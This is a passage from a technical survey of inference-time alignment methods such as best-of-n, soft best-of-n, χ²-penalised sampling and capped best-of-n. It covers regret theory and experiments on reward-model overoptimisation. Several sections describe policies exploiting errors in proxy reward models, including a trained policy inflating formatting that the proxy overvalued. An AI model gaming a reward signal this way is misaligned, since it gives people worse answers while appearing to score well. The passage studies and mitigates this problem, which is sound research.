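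The output can be inaccurate even when δ is small. In the 73-draw example, suppose we lower the ceiling so that the method accepts the worse response 7.3 times as often. Only the better response, which makes up 1% of draws, now exceeds the ceiling. The average number of draws falls from 73 to 27, but the method returns the better response 27% of the time instead of 73%. Madhow and colleagues therefore train the baseline to minimise a bound on the sampling error, which depends on both how far values stray from the baseline and how often they exceed it.

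Their guarantee is in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. The distance from exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates is at most

[2δ/(1−c)²]·Σₜ exp(Jₜ + 2ε₀),

where Jₜ is the lowest achievable training loss at step t, ε₀ is the error from limited training data, and c is a limit on how often proposals from any one state exceed the baseline. A separate term covers errors in the value estimates. The bound adds up over steps, so δ has to be small when there are many of them.

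In a two-dimensional test, only about 0.1% of the original model's outputs earned the reward. The method needed 5.5 times the computation of an unguided sample, compared with 69 times for exact rejection sampling. It also needed about a seventh of the proposals that best-of-n used for comparable results. Errors in the value estimates kept both rejection samplers from matching the true tilted policy.

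The language experiments used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. The task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter.

| Method | Average reward | Computation relative to one unguided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Exact rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
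| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

Learned baselines kept nearly all of rejection sampling's reward with about an eighth of the compute, not counting the training of the value model. These runs used δ = 0.5, for which the theoretical bound on total variation distance is above 1, the largest value that distance can take, so the evidence for accuracy on LLaDA is entirely experimental. The experiments mainly compared the method with rejection sampling and best-of-n, so they do not show how it compares with a model trained by RLHF.

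### SLOP and the temperature of the reference model

The methods so far take the reference policy as given. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also adjust its temperature. Their target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α·exp(r(y)/β).

With α = 1, this is the usual tilted policy. A larger α favours responses that are likely under the reference model. For two responses with equal rewards and reference probabilities of 60% and 40%, α = 2 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. Adding (α−1)·log π_ref(y) to r(y)/β gives the same policy, so the method can use soft best-of-n with an adjusted reward.

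SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, extends soft best-of-n to several models. It combines model log-probabilities and reward scores, giving each model or reward a weight that may be negative. The 1/n guarantee of soft best-of-n carries over, but SLOP approaches the weighted pool rather than the RLHF optimum for the original reference policy.

The constant in that guarantee can also be huge. With α = 2, two 200-token responses whose average log-probability per token differs by 0.1 have selection weights that differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. In their maths experiments, Wang and colleagues used average log-probability per token to avoid length bias. This also keeps the weights manageable, but the target is then no longer a product of the models' actual probabilities.

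Those experiments combined four small language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 answers per question and all four scored them. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on 200 questions with known answers and tested on the other 1,119. The baseline was best-of-n using either one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four, whichever was most accurate. Accuracy is averaged over several values of n from 20 to 200.

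| Model writing the answers | Single sample | Best-of-n | SLOP sampling | Highest SLOP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-n are modest and disappear for the strongest model. SLOP also had an advantage because its weights were tuned on correct answers, which the best-of-n scores did not use.

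### What distance from the tilted policy tests

Distance from the tilted policy shows only how accurately a method samples from its target, and researchers can measure it directly only in small problems, such as the three-token task. Rohatgi and colleagues could not estimate the divergence in their language-model experiments, so they relied on accuracy, diversity and partial measures of the distribution.

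A method can sample accurately from the target distribution and still give poor answers. Always choosing the candidate with the highest weighted score, as in the last column of the SLOP table, gave more accurate answers than sampling for all four models, even though it does not sample from the distribution that the 1/n guarantee concerns. On maths questions with one correct answer, reproducing the target's variety has little value.

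The tilted policy may be a poor target even when the reward is correct. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, for a user who values the answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, the exact tilted policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, so a perfect sampler would still usually give this user the less useful answer. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises the neutral answer to 69%. With only two answers, this is the same as reducing β to a third, and it raises the divergence from the reference policy from 0.07 to 1.0 nats. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what else the model loses as it moves away from the reference policy, and distance from the tilted policy does not measure that loss.

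## When the reward model is wrong

The results so far assume that methods maximise the true reward, but a learned reward model is only a proxy for it. If a reward–KL curve plots this proxy, a method can score well by finding answers that the reward model overrates.

An example adapted from *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* has three kinds of answer. The reward model correctly scores good answers above ordinary ones but gives its highest score to a rare kind of flawed answer.

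| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.75% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.25% | 1 | 0 |

The exact best-of-n distribution then gives these averages.

| n | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 3.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
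| 1,000 | 5.41 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as n grows, but the true reward peaks at about n = 30 and then collapses, because with enough draws best-of-n nearly always finds a flawed answer that the proxy scores highly.

Ranking the methods by proxy reward also puts them in the wrong order. At 2.07 nats, the policy tilted by the proxy has a higher proxy reward than best-of-30 (0.49 against 0.29), as the ceiling theorem requires, but a lower true reward (0.37 against 0.91). In this example, no choice of β raises the tilted policy's true reward above 0.57.

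### Regret and coverage

Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the expected true reward of a comparator policy minus that of the method under study. The comparator can be any policy, such as one that always gives good answers. Regret has no term for drift from the reference policy, so staying close to that policy helps a method only if doing so leads to higher true reward.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues relate regret to two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses,

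ε² = E over y from π_ref of [(r̂(y) − r*(y))²],

where r̂ is the proxy reward and r* the true one. The other is the coverage coefficient of the comparator π_c,

C = E over y from π_c of [π_c(y)/π_ref(y)].

C is 1 when the comparator is the reference policy. If the comparator is the reference policy restricted to a set of responses with total probability p, C is 1/p. In the example, C is about 10.3 for the policy that always gives good answers.

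The two quantities matter together because a reward model with a small average error on the reference policy's output can still have a large error on outputs that policy rarely produces. Suppose the reward model is exact on 99% of the reference policy's output and wrong by 0.5 on the other 1%. Then ε² is 0.0025, but a policy that produces only that 1% has an average error of 0.5 and a coverage coefficient of 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most √(C·ε²), where C is its coverage coefficient. The policy in this example reaches that bound, since √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5.

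Huang and colleagues prove a matching limit on what any algorithm can guarantee. For any algorithm and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a problem in which its regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.0025, the limit is 0.125. Extra samples don't help, because the algorithm never observes the true reward. The limit describes the worst case, and regret can be much smaller if the reward model's errors fall where they do little harm.

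### What best-of-n can guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n's regret is at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided n is large enough relative to C. The first term reflects the risk that n draws include nothing as good as the comparator's answers. The second reflects overoptimisation. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n, and its average reward error can reach √(n·ε²).

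The single parameter n controls both terms. Ignoring the logarithm, they balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which makes the regret proportional to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. With ε = 0.001, that means 0.01 rather than 0.001, ignoring constants. A better proof couldn't close this gap, because for every n there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Even knowing C and ε exactly wouldn't make it possible to choose an n with a better guarantee.

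Best-of-n does better under a stricter coverage condition that limits the largest value of π_c(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its average. If that maximum is C∞, the first term falls to exp(−n/C∞), and setting n to about C∞·log(1/ε) reduces the regret to about √(C∞·ε²·log(1/ε)). This matches the best possible dependence on ε, apart from the logarithm.

The two coefficients can differ greatly. For example, suppose a comparator gives 1% probability to a response whose reference probability is one in a million, and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats and its C is about 101, but its C∞ is 10,000.

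### A χ² penalty at inference time

The remedy in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, where the χ² divergence of a policy is half of its coverage coefficient minus one. The penalty therefore acts directly on the quantity that determines how much harm reward errors can do. The exact solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, [r̂(y) − λ]/β),

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below λ disappear. Above λ, the weight grows linearly with the reward, whereas in the tilted policy it grows exponentially.

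InferenceTimePessimism samples from this policy approximately. It draws n responses, sorts them by score and finds the λ at which their weights average one. It then accepts each of a set of draws with a probability proportional to its weight, so that it always accepts a response with the highest possible reward. If it accepts nothing, it returns a fresh draw from the reference policy. With a maximum reward of 1, the method needs roughly 1/β draws, times a logarithmic factor. At β = 0.05 that is roughly 20 draws times the logarithmic factor, compared with the 485 million draws that exact rejection sampling from the KL-tilted policy can need.

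Once n is large enough, the regret is at most about

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the lower limit up to a constant. Since n doesn't appear in the bound, drawing more samples can't push performance below it. The parameter β still needs tuning, because nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt.

### Experiments on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested the method by generating about 20,000 responses to each GSM8K question with several small language models and resampling from them. They used four reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B. Each cell below gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, first for best-of-8,192 and then for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β.

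| Reference model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / +0.3 | +1.2 / +1.3 | +5.7 / +5.4 | +5.9 / +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / +4.2 | +22.5 / +25.4 | +58.3 / +57.3 | +63.7 / +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / +5.2 | +11.5 / +14.4 | +27.4 / +27.5 | +30.5 / +29.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 performed worse than not selecting at all, and the χ² penalty prevented this loss. With the strongest, the penalty hurt performance, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On one question that the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a larger n could only help.

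The researchers tuned β but fixed n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as their method. The experiments therefore support the claim that the penalty protects against too large an n, but not the claim that it gives better answers than tuned best-of-n.

Their explanation is that GSM8K answers are either right or wrong. The natural comparator, π_c, is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, so π_c/π_ref is the same for every correct answer. C and C∞ are then equal, and tuned best-of-n should in theory be nearly optimal.

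### Win rate instead of average reward

In March 2026 Sriraman and Block replied to the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that mean squared error is a poor error measure for best-of-n, because doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n returns. Reward models also learn from comparisons, which provide little information about the scale of a true reward, if a true reward exists.

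They instead measure a reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two independent draws from the reference policy is better. A case where only one of the rewards scores the draws equally counts as half a disagreement. In the example of three kinds of answer, the two rewards disagree only when exactly one of the draws is flawed, so ε_pw is about 0.5%. They measure success by the win rate against the reference policy under the true reward, and regret by the shortfall in that win rate.

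Their measure of coverage is also different:

E_M = Σ max(0, π_c(y) − M·π_ref(y)).

E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the reference probability. For the comparator that gives 1% to a response with a reference probability of one in a million, E_M at M = 100 is 0.0099. Giving up on that response lowers the win rate by at most about one percentage point, whatever its reward.

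Up to a constant, best-of-n's regret in win rate is at most

n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_m, with m = n/log(1/ε_pw).

No algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. To prove the lower bound, we take a small set of responses that the algorithm seldom returns, raise their true reward, and choose a comparator that concentrates on them. This barely affects the pairwise error because the set has so little probability under the reference policy.

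The same paper shows why a loss in average reward is harder to bound than a loss in win rate. If rewards have no upper limit, the shortfall in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as both the pairwise error and E_M approach zero. This is because a few misranked answers can have enormous rewards, while each can lower the win rate by at most one comparison.

### Capping best-of-n

Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant with a cap, M. It draws n responses, keeps the top n/M by proxy score (rounded up) and returns one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it chooses among the top 100. However large n is, no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, and the regret is at most about E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/n. As n grows, the variant approaches sampling from the top 1/M of the reference policy's responses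 by proxy score. This is the exact solution when E_M replaces KL as the penalty, with a weight equal to the maximum reward.

The next table compares the methods, each at its best setting, on the three kinds of answer. The capped and χ² rows assume enough draws to reach their exact target policies.

| Method | Good answers | Flawed answers | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted by the proxy, β ≈ 0.37 | 17.0% | 3.3% | 0.57 | 52.2% |
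| Best-of-30 | 88.5% | 7.2% | 0.91 | 86.1% |
| χ² penalty, β ≈ 0.027 | 90.7% | 9.3% | 0.91 | 86.3% |
| Capped, M = 10 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.975 | 92.8% |
| Always good | 100% | 0% | 1 | 95.1% |

The χ² penalty gives each flawed answer four times the weight of a good one, because their proxy scores are 1 and 0.25 respectively. The capped method gives both the same weight once they are in the top tenth. Its regret in win rate is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the χ² method.

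Sriraman and Block prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. For instance, if the good answers' proxy score falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the best χ² policy wins only 62.9% of comparisons and its regret is about 14 times that of the capped method. The results for best-of-n and the capped method don't change, because the ranking is the same.

The proof compares the χ² method with the capped variant, not with ordinary best-of-n. In the table, best-of-30 is no better than the χ² method. Optimality up to a logarithmic factor allows such differences. The capped variant also needs a good choice of M, and its authors expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where people can tune n.

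### Why the two results are compatible

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error | Pairwise disagreement |
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
| Coverage of the comparator | Average probability ratio | Probability above M times the reference |
| Best-of-n with tuned n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
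| Method that tolerates large n | χ² penalty | Random choice from the top 1/M |

A small ranking error doesn't imply a small root-mean-square error, or vice versa. In the example, the proxy misranks 0.5% of pairs, but its root-mean-square error is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it scores ordinary answers at 0 instead of 0.5. For the policy that always gives good answers, √(C·ε²) is 1.7, which is larger than the whole range of the reward. The χ² method's guarantee is therefore vacuous here, and the method's poor win rate doesn't contradict the guarantee.

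Conversely, if most responses have almost equal true rewards, tiny errors in the proxy can misrank nearly a quarter of all pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. The pairwise analysis would then be of little use, even though choosing wrongly among near-equal answers barely lowers the average reward.

Both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal for pass/fail rewards, where average reward and win rate are effectively the same. They disagree about graded rewards, where the answer depends on whether the size of a reward difference means anything, the question raised earlier about win rate.

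Both theories' bounds are also loose at realistic error rates. If the proxy misranks 5% of pairs, n·ε_pw reaches 1 at n = 20, where the bound becomes vacuous. InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted more than a quarter of labellers' choices, though much of that error reflects disagreement among the labellers. The bounds explain why an intermediate n works best, but developers can't use them to choose n.

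Both also take the reward model as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead ask when a good enough selection rule can be learned from labelled candidates. They consider only pass/fail rewards and assume that the reference policy passes with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. About (1/γ)·log(1/δ) candidates then include a passing one with probability 1 − δ. For γ = 10% and δ = 1%, that is 47 candidates. Their learner runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons between candidates. It can succeed if and only if there is a limit to how many pairs of responses the possible reward functions can order in every combination.

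### Soft best-of-n and the largest error

Soft best-of-n's random choice among its candidates limits how strongly it pursues the highest score. Aminian and colleagues, in work published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, bound its regret against the policy with the highest true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with their β converted to the KL penalty used here, the bound is

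√ε_β·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2·log[1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n]) + β·log C_true.

C_proxy is one over the reference probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for the true reward. The error term ε_β is close to the mean squared error when β is large, and rises to the largest squared error on any response as β goes to zero.

A smaller β therefore shrinks the last term but gives more weight to the reward model's worst mistakes. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as β goes to 0, where the last term vanishes and ε_β is the largest squared error. Aminian and colleagues derive a condition under which some positive β gives a smaller bound than β = 0.

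In this bound, n appears only in a term that shrinks as n grows, whereas the earlier bound for best-of-n grows with √n. The two are consistent because this bound already allows for the largest error anywhere, so it doesn't need to increase when best-of-n finds that error. This also means the bound can be very large. In the example, the flawed answers have an error of 1 and C_proxy is 400, so the first term alone exceeds 20. A smaller bound for soft best-of-n doesn't prove that its regret is smaller.

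Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. In the example, smoothing also limits the damage from an excessive n, but it does not match a well-chosen n. With unlimited draws and β ≈ 0.37, soft best-of-n earns a true reward of 0.57, compared with 0.08 for best-of-1,000 and 0.91 for best-of-30.

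### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence doesn't rule out severe overoptimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

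Such a policy makes rare, enormous scores slightly more likely, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, where average reward rose by about 10 points at a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. If those scores are errors, the gain is worthless. But a true reward with light tails can't change much at a small divergence. If it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, its average can rise by at most 0.14σ at a divergence of 0.01 nats, however much the proxy changes.

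Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. In that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, reducing β raises it without limit. With independent normal distributions of equal spread, tilting raises the true reward and the error by the same amount, so half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The result depends on independence, which they think does not hold in practice. It does not hold in the three-answer example either, because the reward model overestimates the worst answers most.

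Switching from KL-regularised training to best-of-n probably doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, high scores mostly indicate large errors, and the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference policy's average.

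In a test of whether real reward models have heavy tails, Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found a best score of 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 but add 13 nats of divergence, because the sequence is so improbable.

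These tests suggest that the extreme case didn't apply to that reward model. But they measured the tails of the score, not of the error, and covered only two fairly small reward models. Even with heavy-tailed errors, training might not find the policies in the theorem. An upper limit on the reward rules out the unbounded version, though a high limit can still allow a large false gain.

### Whether KL is the right divergence

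KL has practical advantages as the benchmark's measure of drift. It adds up over tokens, and researchers can estimate it for a trained model by averaging log-ratios over its responses. The coverage coefficient averages the ratios themselves, so for long answers a few rare responses can dominate the estimate. Most RLHF training penalises KL, and this penalty gives the exact solution that the benchmark uses.

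KL divergence barely increases when a policy makes a rare response much more likely, which is where reward errors do the most damage. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient C is at least exp(KL), but a given KL puts no upper limit on C. A general inequality in Sriraman and Block's paper shows how little a KL budget guarantees about coverage. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats could place up to 34% of its probability on responses that are more than 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. If its coverage coefficient is 7.4, the smallest value compatible with 2 nats, it could place at most 0.6% on such responses.

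The argument for χ² is strongest when developers trust the scale of the reward and have reason to think its squared error is small. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in some cases, the KL-tilted policy cannot match the χ² guarantee at any β. For rewards learned from comparisons, E_M is better justified because it suits pairwise error and win rate and also indicates how many samples a method needs. However, it requires choosing M, and different values can rank two policies differently.

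In the three-answer example, the scale of the reward matters more than the choice of divergence. KL regularisation reaches a true reward of 0.95 at the best β if the objective uses each answer's percentile rank under the proxy instead of its raw score. With raw scores, the χ² penalty reaches 0.91 and KL only 0.57. KL is therefore still a reasonable horizontal axis for comparing how far methods drift, but a low KL is not evidence that an answer with a high proxy reward also has a high true reward.

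## Experiments with a simulated true reward

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need the true reward of many responses at many levels of optimisation. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at that scale, so researchers often replace human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller proxy model, and it scores the responses a policy gives after optimising the proxy.

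Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the first systematic study of overoptimisation in language models. Later comparisons of best-of-n with reinforcement learning often start from their curves, although they warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### How the simulation worked

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were used for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

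Gao and colleagues then optimised each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. For PPO, they mostly kept the default settings, set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs, and measured the divergence of the trained policy. For best-of-n, they used the usual formula for the divergence, which gives only an upper bound. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

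### The two fitted laws

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but the curves had different shapes. The fitted laws use the distance d = √KL. Below, the coefficients a and b replace the paper's α and β to avoid confusion with the symbol for the KL penalty.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d·(a − b·d) | d·(a − b·log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
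| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last three rows follow from the first by calculus. The values of a and b depend on both the method and the proxy. For example, if best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.2, its gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which no practical n can reach.

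The coefficient a describes the initial gain. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, and gold reward rose more slowly even at the start. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to ordinary noise in the proxy, which, like the independent normal errors described earlier, reduces each gain by a constant fraction but never makes the gold reward fall. They therefore attribute most of the later decline, which b describes, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods. Under PPO, the results for proxies of every size could be fitted with the same value of a.

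Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated the PPO law from small divergences to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the results at larger divergences when they chose the law's form. The PPO law cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives extrapolated less well or needed another coefficient.

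The PPO law also predicts that retraining the reward model during optimisation, over k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay constant and that the distances sum across rounds, which Gao and colleagues left for later work to test.

### Which method came out ahead

As KL divergence increased, PPO gained and lost gold reward more slowly than best-of-n. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with log n. Each PPO update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

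The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. On this evidence, best-of-n is preferable for limiting drift, and PPO for reaching the highest gold reward if training can be stopped at the right point.

The KL comparison is weak evidence about KL-regularised RLHF because the PPO runs set the KL penalty to zero. Their training objective therefore did not target the tilted policy for any positive β. A large divergence is also unsurprising, since nothing in the objective discouraged drift from the starting model, and PPO's limit on the size of each update only slows that drift.

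### What the KL penalty changed

Only one group of runs used a KL penalty, and in it the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as expected if training moves closer to the tilted policy, but did not measurably change the gold reward. In effect, the penalty worked like early stopping, because a penalised run settled at a point on the gold reward–KL curve that an unpenalised run would pass through.

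Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it held generally, the unpenalised curves could replace KL-regularised ones on a plot of gold reward against KL. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but may require more training steps.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a KL penalty (β = 0.005) throughout its main runs. It trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The gold reward, the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, levelled off instead of collapsing, while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and proxy.

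Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is limited. Gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with β = 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05. The two higher settings had only one random seed each, and gold reward fell by as much as 0.10 elsewhere in the study. The experiment also differs from the one by Gao and colleagues in its models, data and training algorithm, any of which could explain why gold reward didn't collapse.

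The same study shows that training and best-of-n can exploit a reward model in different ways. The Qwen proxy overvalued formatting such as headings and bullet points. When a Qwen policy was trained against it, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward. Best-of-n with the same proxy showed no such effect. Training can make a behaviour far more common, while best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy already gives. However, best-of-n was tested only up to n = 256, a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats, so part of the difference may reflect weaker optimisation.

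### Combining several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main trends with open models and then tried to prevent the decline. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy had 1.4 billion, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

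As a remedy, they trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The last two are conservative because a response that only one proxy overrates gains little from them.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single proxy. The conservative ways of combining the proxies' scores showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did overoptimise with noisy labels.

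These percentages make the improvement look larger than the win rates do, even though both use the gold model as the judge. With noisy labels, the variance-penalised ensemble won 58% of comparisons with single proxies at n = 12,500. A few large improvements can raise the average reward considerably without adding many wins.

For PPO, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. With noisy labels, β = 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. An RLHF baseline with one reward model and a badly chosen β can therefore be much weaker than the method allows.

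This benefit from the penalty doesn't contradict the early-stopping result. Coste and colleagues compared the penalties by gold reward after a fixed 3,000 training steps, not at equal divergence, so a larger penalty could improve the final gold reward simply by keeping the policy from moving past the peak.

Coste and colleagues' results cast doubt on using a proxy's test accuracy to predict how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But in one of Coste and colleagues' experiments, which included five single proxies, optimising against the one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did.

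### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, which has a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO, which has a squared loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They ran each method with seven settings of β.

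GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the data set. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Weakly constrained runs usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

The PPO law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the PPO law. The results support √KL as the scale for each curve but don't show that direct training follows the PPO law rather than the best-of-n law. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish similar curves.

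Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because the data do not determine a single best policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference policy gives these two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, even one that nearly always produces the third. The third response does not appear in the data, so the loss does not penalise giving it high probability. In a small artificial problem, all three training methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

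The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on preference pairs also had little or no relationship with the quality of the policy's summaries. A DPO baseline can therefore fit its training data well and still represent KL-regularised RLHF poorly. Choosing the checkpoint with the best win rate would give a much stronger baseline than using the last one.

### Why KL is a poor common scale

These experiments use KL divergence to measure both drift from the reference policy and how strongly a method has optimised. The second use causes problems when the methods differ, because a policy can move far from the reference without optimising anything, and a small move can change its behaviour a great deal.

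For example, suppose a policy opens every answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, then continues exactly as the reference policy would. Its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as that of best-of-270. If the greeting affects neither reward, the policy gains nothing, while best-of-270 may improve the answers considerably. Conversely, the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues shows that a tiny divergence can allow a very large rise in proxy reward.

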